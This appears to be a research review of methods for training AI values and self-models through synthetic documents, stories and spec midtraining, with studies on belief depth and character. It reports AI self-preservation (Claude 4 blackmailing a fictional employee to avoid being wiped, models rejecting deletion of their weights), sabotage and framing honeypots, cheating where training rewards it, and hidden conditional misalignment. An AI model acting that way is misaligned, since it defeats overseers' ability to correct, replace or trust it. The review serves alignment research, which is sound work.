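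The model trained on documents scored 77 percent, and the one trained on answers scored 40 percent. After 2,500 samples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000 samples, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

The documents contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers contained 0.19 million, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effect of the amount of text. The scores also measure more than compassion. Unrelated training raised the second model's score from 40 to nearly 52 percent, presumably because the model got better at answering questions.

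Another of their experiments bears more directly on self-models. They wrote 5,400 documents claiming that well-trained AI assistants come to care about animals on their own, and another 5,400 praising concern for animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI made the model noticeably more compassionate. So the model applied a claim about AIs to its own answers, which is the extra step that the analogy with debiasing depends on.

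Compassion faded after a few thousand ordinary samples, while the effect of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* survived far more training. The amount of text is a more likely explanation than the order of training, since even the smallest amount in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 100 times what Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. They suggest that order may be responsible, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. But in their experiment on AI identity they started from a base model, and ordinary example answers still greatly reduced compassion, though training the same model with rewards from another AI didn't.

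### A persona from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments in the assistant's voice to the pretraining text. They wrote a constitution of values and had a language model comment on about 10 percent of the training documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. A hateful forum post, for example, would appear with the assistant's view of it. The comments are written in the first person, average 53 tokens, and follow the same marker that later introduces the assistant's turns in a conversation.

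The main models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in midtraining. There was also an ordinary model and one trained without the harmful documents. All of them then had the same post-training on answers written in the style of the reflections.

Timing mattered a lot on one test, a set of two-choice dilemmas that the training did not target. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Late reflections brought no improvement, and neither did removing the harmful documents. However, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to trick a model into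 harmful answers.

This conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where good examples at the end worked almost as well as good examples throughout. Both results could hold if late text can teach a model how to answer a familiar kind of question, but values that carry over to new situations need longer to form. Similarly, in the debiasing record, gender-swapped text removed much more gender information from BERT when researchers used it from the start than when they added it later. The dilemmas are only one test, though, and Minder and colleagues trained each model once.

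The advantage of early over late reflections on the dilemmas grew with scale, from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the larger model. It also depended on post-training. When the researchers used ordinary example answers instead of ones in the style of the reflections, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They describe this as a failure to bind the assistant to the persona from pretraining.

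To check that the values came from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it would have with the examples included, while the ordinary model never cited them.

The wording of the reflections also mattered. Smaller models trained on third-person reflections did hardly better on questions about the constitution than those trained on none. Most stories about AI are in the third person. The documents about AI and animals were too, and they did change the model's answers, so third-person text can work. It may be less effective when it doesn't identify the speaker as the assistant.

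Further training weakened the persona without erasing it. After 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, all the models did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, but those with early reflections still did better than the rest. Every model also became much less resistant to harmful requests, and the success rate of one set of direct requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

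These models are too small for realistic agentic tests. On the dilemmas, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the two options, because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely. A higher probability for "report it" doesn't show that a model would actually report it.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how closely the tests resembled the documents probably explain much of the conflict. OpenAI's results are the best evidence, because the effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents, even though the models, the dose and the later training were the same on every test. Webster and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small scale when they swapped some first names and tested others.

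*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports an independent experiment from September 2026 that measured distance more precisely, though it didn't exactly repeat the earlier work. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, and wrote a charter of seven rules for choosing a crew. They trained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that needed only five of the rules. All the models learned those five, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller model. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules but never showed an AI applying them.

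The effect was smaller in OpenAI's model even on the original questions, which distance can't explain. Part of the reason is that the model already did well on those questions, so it had less room to improve.

Two comparisons weaken the case for dose as the explanation. Tice and colleagues nearly eliminated bad choices before post-training with 500 million tokens of documents in their late runs, and OpenAI used about 340 million. OpenAI's dose was probably a much smaller share of everything the model had read. But in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which covers doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, large changes in the dose mattered less than small changes in the examples used afterwards.

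Model size had no consistent effect across these experiments. Documents about the charter had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters but a strong effect on the model with 110 billion. The benefit of early reflections also grew with scale, though the larger model was trained on five times as much text. The invented research mode worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably in larger or smaller models. None of these results suggests that larger models simply ignore such documents.

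The kind of later training seems to matter most. In the charter experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned on 8,192 examples where the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which of the two the model should follow. When the two differed in testing, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 2 percent of the examples (164) with ones where the charter pointed to a different crew but the right answer was the cheaper one. Compliance with the charter fell to 13 percent, even though the model had read 190 million tokens about it.

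This is less fragile than it sounds, because the other 98 percent of the examples were neutral between the two motives, so every example that could tell them apart favoured price. The reverse also happened. A model that had read about maximising profit chose the cheaper crew 92 percent of the time, but only 46 percent after 164 examples that favoured the charter. A few demonstrations outweighed a great deal of description. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a programming task in post-training that happens to reward cheating.

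The model that now ignored the charter could still recite its rules, and its answers still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. In ordinary conversation, it looked the same as the model that followed the charter. This gap between words and conduct is wider than most debiasing studies found, and the debiasing record would lead us to expect it.

Rewards had a similar effect even without conflicting examples. In another model, fine-tuning on the neutral examples preserved a 34-point effect of the charter documents. Training on the same neutral tasks with rewards, and without written reasoning, left an effect of only 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheaper crew. Picking the lowest price is easier than applying seven rules in order, so a model rewarded for right answers may have learned the easier method. Versions that reasoned in writing first sometimes quoted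 the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest one anyway.

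## Anthropic's use of stories and constitutional documents to train Claude

Anthropic has tried this kind of training on Claude and reports better results than OpenAI got. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed its safety training after Claude 4, partly by adding stories about good AIs and documents about Claude's constitution.

This is a developer's account of its own product. The researchers could work on commercial models and their base versions, and could try many variants of each dataset. They also report attempts that worked poorly. But Anthropic chose the tests and has a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't rerun the experiments on Claude.

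### What went wrong with Claude 4

The experiments centre on staged temptations, which Anthropic calls honeypots. In the best known, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and discovers from the emails that he is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. In one published sample, the model calls this an "ethical gray area" but goes ahead, reasoning that its main goal matters more. Other honeypots tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

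Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or another part of the training, such as the work on coding skills, might have. The third explanation, which they settled on, was that the safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools a model uses as an agent. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

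Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The debiasing record suggested that old behaviour would return in personas the training hadn't covered, and this looks like an example. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the safety training had not fully covered that persona either.

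The researchers also found that reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, reduced misalignment even in their baseline model. That makes it less likely that rewards caused the misalignment.

The evidence that science fiction caused the misalignment is weaker. Training on stories about good AIs lowered the misalignment rate, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The comparison model also had no story stage, when it could have been trained on the same amount of neutral text. This matters because OpenAI's models did at least as well on chat tests after training on documents about badly behaved AIs as after training on no such documents. Anthropic doesn't report training on stories about bad AIs or removing science fiction from Claude's pretraining. Either experiment would better test whether science fiction was the cause.

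### Example answers that give reasons

To reduce misalignment directly, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios much like the honeypot tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The average misalignment rate on three honeypots fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions, such as to operate openly within society's rules and to admit uncertainty about the right course of action. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but now it tended to discuss the ethics of the choice. In one transcript, it points out that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and plans to object through proper channels. Training on the best version of these answers lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times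 as much data lowered it to about 1 percent.

Training on near-copies of the test, however, did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which test for bad behaviour in a much wider range of situations. Anthropic had used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The good score was misleading, as it is when a gender swap is tested on the same word list used to make it. A developer who trains on a test also loses a way of noticing the problem.

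The best set of answers looked quite different from the honeypots and came from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, discusses an earlier blackout caused by automation, and suggests faster responses for measures that are easy to reverse. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the honeypots as about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did best in the audit.

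This counts against the simplest version of the prediction that gains shrink with distance. But the advice data was closer to the test than it looks. The researchers started the dilemmas from a summary of the problem that worried them, a model that takes extreme action to advance its interests. In many of the dilemmas, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, which is the same temptation the model faces in the honeypots.

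The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions made almost no difference.

### Documents and stories

All of that training was on answers. To change what the model expects of AIs, the researchers went back to base models, trained them on synthetic documents, and then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. Without the documents, these models blackmailed in about 65 percent of cases, much higher than the 22 percent that Sonnet 4, a finished assistant, averaged over three honeypots.

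The first experiment used only fiction. The researchers showed a base model the constitution, told it that Claude had written a story about a superintelligent AI that embodied those principles, and let it write the story. They then trained on 14 million tokens of these stories. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, but misalignment on the honeypots fell significantly.

The constitutional documents took more work. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. The researchers asked for some neutral or critical documents so that the collection would resemble real discussion. One subtype was a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Another copy of Claude then rewrote each document, and a final step filtered out those that didn't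 fit the constitution.

About 300 million tokens of this material, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, but the smaller datasets had a slightly different mix, so the trend doesn't reflect quantity alone. A large, well-constructed mix that emphasised positive stories reduced the rate from 65 to 19 percent.

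The researchers also wrote about 12,000 stories, totalling some 30 million tokens, in which characters show what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what they think and feel. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding the stories to the earlier documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

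Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters. They say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well, and they don't report testing the same number of stories without that content.

A model that blackmails in 19 percent of cases is still far too dangerous to use, but Anthropic never meant the documents to work alone. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also trained with better example answers and more varied reinforcement learning, scored zero on these tests.

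### Claude's beliefs and the model's own

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The researchers' main evidence against this is a correlation. The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models were trained on different amounts of text about the constitution. More training could improve recall and behaviour separately, and the two would still correlate. The fall in blackmail is better evidence, since the constitution doesn't directly mention the scenario and a model can't pass the test by reciting the rules. Still, the model that ignored its charter after a few conflicting examples could also recite its rules, so good recall doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

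In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits. Early versions could name more of the traits when asked for important values, but didn't yet reliably show them in conversation.

Anthropic also found that a model trained on the documents answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference persisted after training on high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was not fully attached to the Claude persona.

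In debiasing terms, the documents had taught the model to associate "Claude" directly with certain values, but only part of that association had carried over to its answers about itself. This may be partly because Anthropic's instructions asked for a third party's view of Claude, except in quotations and sample conversations. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, small models learned much less from third-person comments than from first-person ones. Rewriting some of Anthropic's documents in the first person would be an easy way to test this explanation.

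### Reinforcement learning after the documents

The researchers tested whether the gains would last by preparing four versions of a small Claude model. They trained one only on ordinary example answers. They trained the other three first on the constitutional documents, then each on a different set of answers: the same ordinary ones, high-quality ones about avoiding harm, or ones about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and in a light version of the audit.

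This is good evidence that later training doesn't always erase the effect. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The charter experiment rewarded a neutral task, which is closer to what happens when a company trains a model to write code, and those rewards greatly weakened the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk that a model learns to cheat where the training rewards cheating.

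Anthropic also changed the reinforcement learning. It kept the harmful requests in ordinary chat exercises unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Performance on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster. The tools did not change the right answer, so the model had probably learned some of its good behaviour only for plain chats. This fits the diagnosis of poor coverage and requires no assumptions about science fiction.

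### Model spec midtraining

A related method is easier to check because its developers used open models and released some of their data and trained models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a model spec, which describes how a model should behave, as Claude's constitution does. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers. They reasoned that examples show a model what to do but not why, and that the documents could explain why.

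In their first test, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other's by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

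For a realistic test, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending. The example answers were single replies in ordinary chat, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. The table gives average misalignment rates.

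| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of answers | 5% | 7% |

After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 also needed only about one fortieth as many examples to reach the same misalignment rate. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, up to 80,000, Qwen3's misalignment rate came close to zero without the documents. Li and colleagues accept that the method might add little to the much heavier reasoning training that companies do, though the test was too easy by then to tell.

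The test differed from the example answers more in format than in subject, since the spec dealt directly with a model's fear of replacement. So the result shows that a model can apply what it learns from chat when it works with tools. It is weaker evidence about bad behaviour that the spec's writers hadn't thought of.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with extra rules. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that example answers work better when they include reasons.

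### Outside checks on the method

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* includes an independent attempt to reproduce both experiments. For the self-preservation test, the researchers remeasured the released models and found similar misalignment rates, 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3. They then replaced some of the good example answers with answers that violated the spec. With 2 percent bad answers, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model trained without the documents. With 20 percent bad answers, the rate was 67 percent, about the same as before any training on the spec, though a model trained on the same answers without the documents had an even higher rate. Qwen3 was more robust, returning to its original rate only when 80 percent of the answers were bad.

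So the documents offered some protection here, whereas in the charter experiment a similar share of conflicting examples nearly eliminated their effect. One likely reason is that most of the answers here still supported the spec, while the remaining charter examples were neutral between the two motives.

The cheese result was less reliable. Documents praising American culture might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without any help from the cheese. To separate the two, let T be how often a model expresses the value. The effect that depends on combining documents and cheese is

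T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

If these four rates were 70, 40, 55 and 40 percent, the combination would add 15 points beyond the sum of the parts' separate effects. The researchers calculated this extra effect for two values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the original experiment, showed a 16-point effect for American culture and none for affordability. The reproduction was approximate and used one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues used four. But it suggests that documents don't reliably determine which lesson a model draws from ambiguous examples.

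Anthropic also hopes that training on part of a character will bring out the rest. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested a similar idea with an invented programming language, Python 4. Models trained first on documents describing all its features, then on solutions that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. They got better at the four rules the solutions used and worse at the other four. In the largest model, use of the missing rules fell from about 75 to 50 percent. The solutions may have taught the models that those rules were optional. If a character works the same way, example answers that show honesty but never show an AI accepting correction could weaken what the documents taught about correction. But values may be more closely connected to each other than rules about punctuation and number formats are.

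Google DeepMind trained Gemini on advice-style conversations modelled on Anthropic's, which improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, including one where a user tries to get an AI therapist to confirm delusions. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. The evidence is therefore stronger for the advice data than for the documents, Anthropic's other method.

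The DeepMind researchers also found that a pattern can do harm even when every example looks sensible. Conversations meant to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when necessary made it ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Many of their documents had the same plot, in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. They removed this plot because they thought it was teaching the wrong lesson. Anthropic's many document types and rewriting steps may have worked partly by preventing such repetition.

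### Why stories worked here and not in the smaller study

Fiction about kind AIs barely helped the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*, but 14 million tokens of it helped Claude. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because the two collections that barely helped were much larger, at about 880 million and 350 million tokens. But those collections made up only 1 to 2 percent of a midtraining mix, while Anthropic trained on its stories in a separate stage, so the higher concentration of stories may have helped.

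The stories differed more in content. In the unsuccessful ones, the AI was often not the main character. Anthropic's first stories were about a superintelligent AI acting on its principles, and the later ones narrated how the character made decisions. This kind of narration can affect a model. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on stories about people helping with spreadsheets. The helpers always gave good advice, and only their body language suggested whether they enjoyed the work. When later offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the model chose the spreadsheet 66 percent of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets and 16 percent if they had seemed to dislike them.

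In the same experiments, the researchers mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones and gave each group a different odd habit, such as bringing up bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. A story should therefore work better if its hero resembles the assistant. But a lack of resemblance can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Huckleberry Finn's AI companion was also kind and steadfast. The companion probably had too few hard decisions to make.

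Strong resemblance also makes mistakes in the stories more serious. In another of these experiments, 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a friendly helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. GPT-4.1 then gave such advice in 16 percent of conversations with a rude user but never with a polite one, so a developer who tested it only with polite questions would have missed the problem.

The way researchers tested the models may matter as much as the stories. The smaller study asked base models to choose between two described actions, which is more like a quiz than a story. Anthropic first gave its models some of Claude's chat training, which may have attached the stories' character to the assistant. Minder and colleagues found that post-training must make this connection. Anthropic then tested the models on a scenario with a threatened AI, a secret affair and a deadline. If Claude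 does treat that scenario as a story, it is unsurprising that training on better stories changes how it acts. Fiction should then help less with something undramatic, such as cheating on a programming task, and OpenAI's mixed results on tests of that kind are at least compatible with this explanation.

Claude is also a much more capable model. Nobody has yet trained Claude on the Huckleberry Finn collection or a small model on Anthropic's stories, so the explanations remain hard to separate. The most likely explanation is that fiction works when it shows an AI much like the assistant making difficult choices for stated reasons.

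### Newer Claude models

Anthropic says it has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. Its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, mostly describe continued improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 but was less aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. Progress wasn't steady, since Anthropic rated the more powerful Mythos 5 only about as aligned as Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, where it scored particularly high on following the constitution.

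These results are what one would expect if the stories and documents work, but they can't show how much the stories contributed, because Anthropic changes many things between models and doesn't publish results for a version trained without the stories.

The scores may also be too favourable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model realises it is being tested. It also points out that the models doing the grading come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This risk is most serious for the scores on following the constitution, because Claude learns from documents about the constitution that an earlier Claude wrote and revised. If another Claude then grades its conduct, all three could misread a passage in the same way.

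## Tests of how deeply a trained-in belief or character holds

A model trained on stories about honest AIs may have made honesty part of the role it plays, or it may only have learned what to write when someone asks. Good answers fit both possibilities, and so does good conduct on a test if the model has learned to recognise that kind of test. To tell the two apart, researchers can test the model in situations far from its training data, press it to take its answers back, and inspect its internal representations. They have done all three for planted facts, but have done less of this work on a model's picture of itself.

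### Planted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in language models and measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects answers in contexts only loosely related to the fact and survives a direct challenge. The model also represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. "Belief" is shorthand for these three measurable properties.

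One planted fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers tested how far this belief spread by asking the model for code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged it by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, or by having Claude argue against the fact over four turns. They also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted facts.

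One study compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first stated the fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts written by Claude. The second edited the model's weights directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) in which the fact was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Direct editing did badly throughout. On loosely related tasks, prompting worked about as well as training on documents, but the model often gave up the prompted fact under pressure. Beliefs from documents mostly held, and extra reasoning time made little difference. The probe classified most facts planted by prompts or documents as true.

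A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from real knowledge, still picked out most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe caught. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

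Training on the documents worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability that the model assigned to a false statement before training predicted fairly well how deeply it would hold the statement afterwards.

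By that standard, a claim about how one new assistant behaves should be easy to plant, because little existing text contradicts it, while the claim that AIs in general never deceive anyone should be harder. Slocum and colleagues planted isolated facts, and they caution that values may work differently.

To find out what makes documents effective, the researchers started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the planted story in places and contained blanks such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story or more direct about the fact helped a lot. Making them more realistic helped much less, and citing famous experts instead of invented ones made no difference. A likely reason is that a single belief helps a model predict thousands of documents only if they are consistent with one another.

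With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the loosely related tasks. This supports the prediction that variety of coverage matters more than volume. A developer who tested only with direct questions could therefore easily settle for a repetitive collection. Including critical documents for realism, as Anthropic did, probably adds little, but it needn't do harm, since a critic can dislike Claude's character without contradicting the other documents' description of it.

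### Beliefs set by a prompt

Training a new model for every fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the slot, and tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

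These beliefs held up better under push-back than beliefs produced by ordinary prompting, but less well than those of models trained on documents about a single fact. The test was mild, with a user asking whether the model was sure and then saying that authoritative sources disagreed.

The difference did not show up in an internal measure. The researchers translated the model's middle-layer states into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were about as rare as in a model trained on documents about that one fact. So a model can abandon a belief in conversation even when this measure shows little sign that it treats the belief as false.

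The researchers also rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This improved several scores, but they point out that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the training had targeted what the scores measured. Anthropic's near-copies of its honeypots caused the same problem.

### Characters

Similar tests show how far a character goes beyond what a model says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and tested claims that people of the time accepted but that are false today, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They placed each claim on a scale using a truth probe:

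(claim's score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A claim scores about 0 if the model represents it like an ordinary falsehood and about 1 if it represents it like an ordinary truth. The table shows how far three kinds of training on answers moved the claims' scores in Llama 3.3 70B, how often the model defended the claims when challenged, and how often it later reasoned from them.

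| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 300 answers produced a model that stayed in character as Darwin 98 percent of the time when asked its name or occupation. When challenged on Darwin's false beliefs, however, it usually withdrew them, often while still speaking as Darwin. The deeper method, character training, comes from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). It starts with about ten first-person statements of character, trains the model to prefer answers that fit them, and then trains it on its own self-descriptions and conversations with itself.

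The last row comes from models with emergent misalignment. It isn't strictly comparable, because the researchers tested those models on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. They did check the amount of training, and a model trained on as much data to take on a character still shifted less. Training on bad advice may therefore change a model more deeply than training meant to give it a character.

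The probe could be measuring how plausible a claim sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Its scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend, with a correlation of 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test synthetic documents, so their results don't show where stories would fall on this scale.

Maiya and colleagues also devised a measure of character that avoids asking the model about itself. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had a second model judge which trait it had chosen from its answer to an ordinary request. After 25,000 such choices, they could rank about 150 traits. The rankings of three different models had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after each learned the same character. Running the same test before and after training on stories would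 show whether an AI prefers to act honestly when nobody mentions honesty.

### Self-description and conduct

Self-reports are a poor substitute for such tests. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour in concrete scenarios. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, the more strongly a model endorsed a statement about itself, the less its behaviour generally matched that statement.

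AI judges can hide a gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-reports on a trait close to helpfulness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings of the models' behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. This adds to the worry about having one Claude grade another.

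After harmful training, a model's description of itself can differ sharply from its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answer, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the well-behaved AI every time, yet the security and legal versions gave a harmful answer to more than 90 percent of the test questions at least once in ten tries.

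This may be because, in a preliminary look inside these models, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked self-assessment. Training could therefore change one and leave the other mostly unchanged.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped the answers by similarity. After training on narrow, harmful data, most models gave many different accounts of themselves. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself normally, but its ability to pick out its own writing fell to about chance.

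There is also good evidence that self-descriptions can affect choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. The dialogues stated no preferences or intentions. One version learned that it was its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and another that it was the running process. The first then rejected a proposal to replace and delete its weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and the second rejected ending its process 52 points more often. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training hadn't simply made them resist all changes.

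These were choices between labelled options in described scenarios, and a statement such as "you end when this process ends" already hints at what is at stake. Still, the result counts against the view that training a self-description changes only how a model describes itself. It also suggests that writers of such stories should be careful about what they identify an AI with. In a version trained to see itself as its weights, approval of being shut down was 74 percent if an identical copy would take over and 18 percent if an unrelated model would.

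Trained-in beliefs are still weaker in roles that differ from the one used in training. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to react as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, in ways that implied a certain belief. The belief carried over to every other role they tried, but at 44 to 88 percent of its original strength.

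### Repairs that leave bad behaviour behind

Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead if it misbehaves only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński, Owain Evans and three colleagues, examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and adding instructions to the training prompts that make the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

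In one dilution experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were harmful, and all the harmful ones contained seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to cooking, but on three versions of those questions that mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave them between 1.4 and 8.7 percent of the time. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. With 90 percent insecure code, the misalignment rate was below 0.4 percent on ordinary prompts but 25 percent on prompts that resembled the coding data. With 20 percent insecure code, the rate on prompts that resembled the coding data was still 22 percent.

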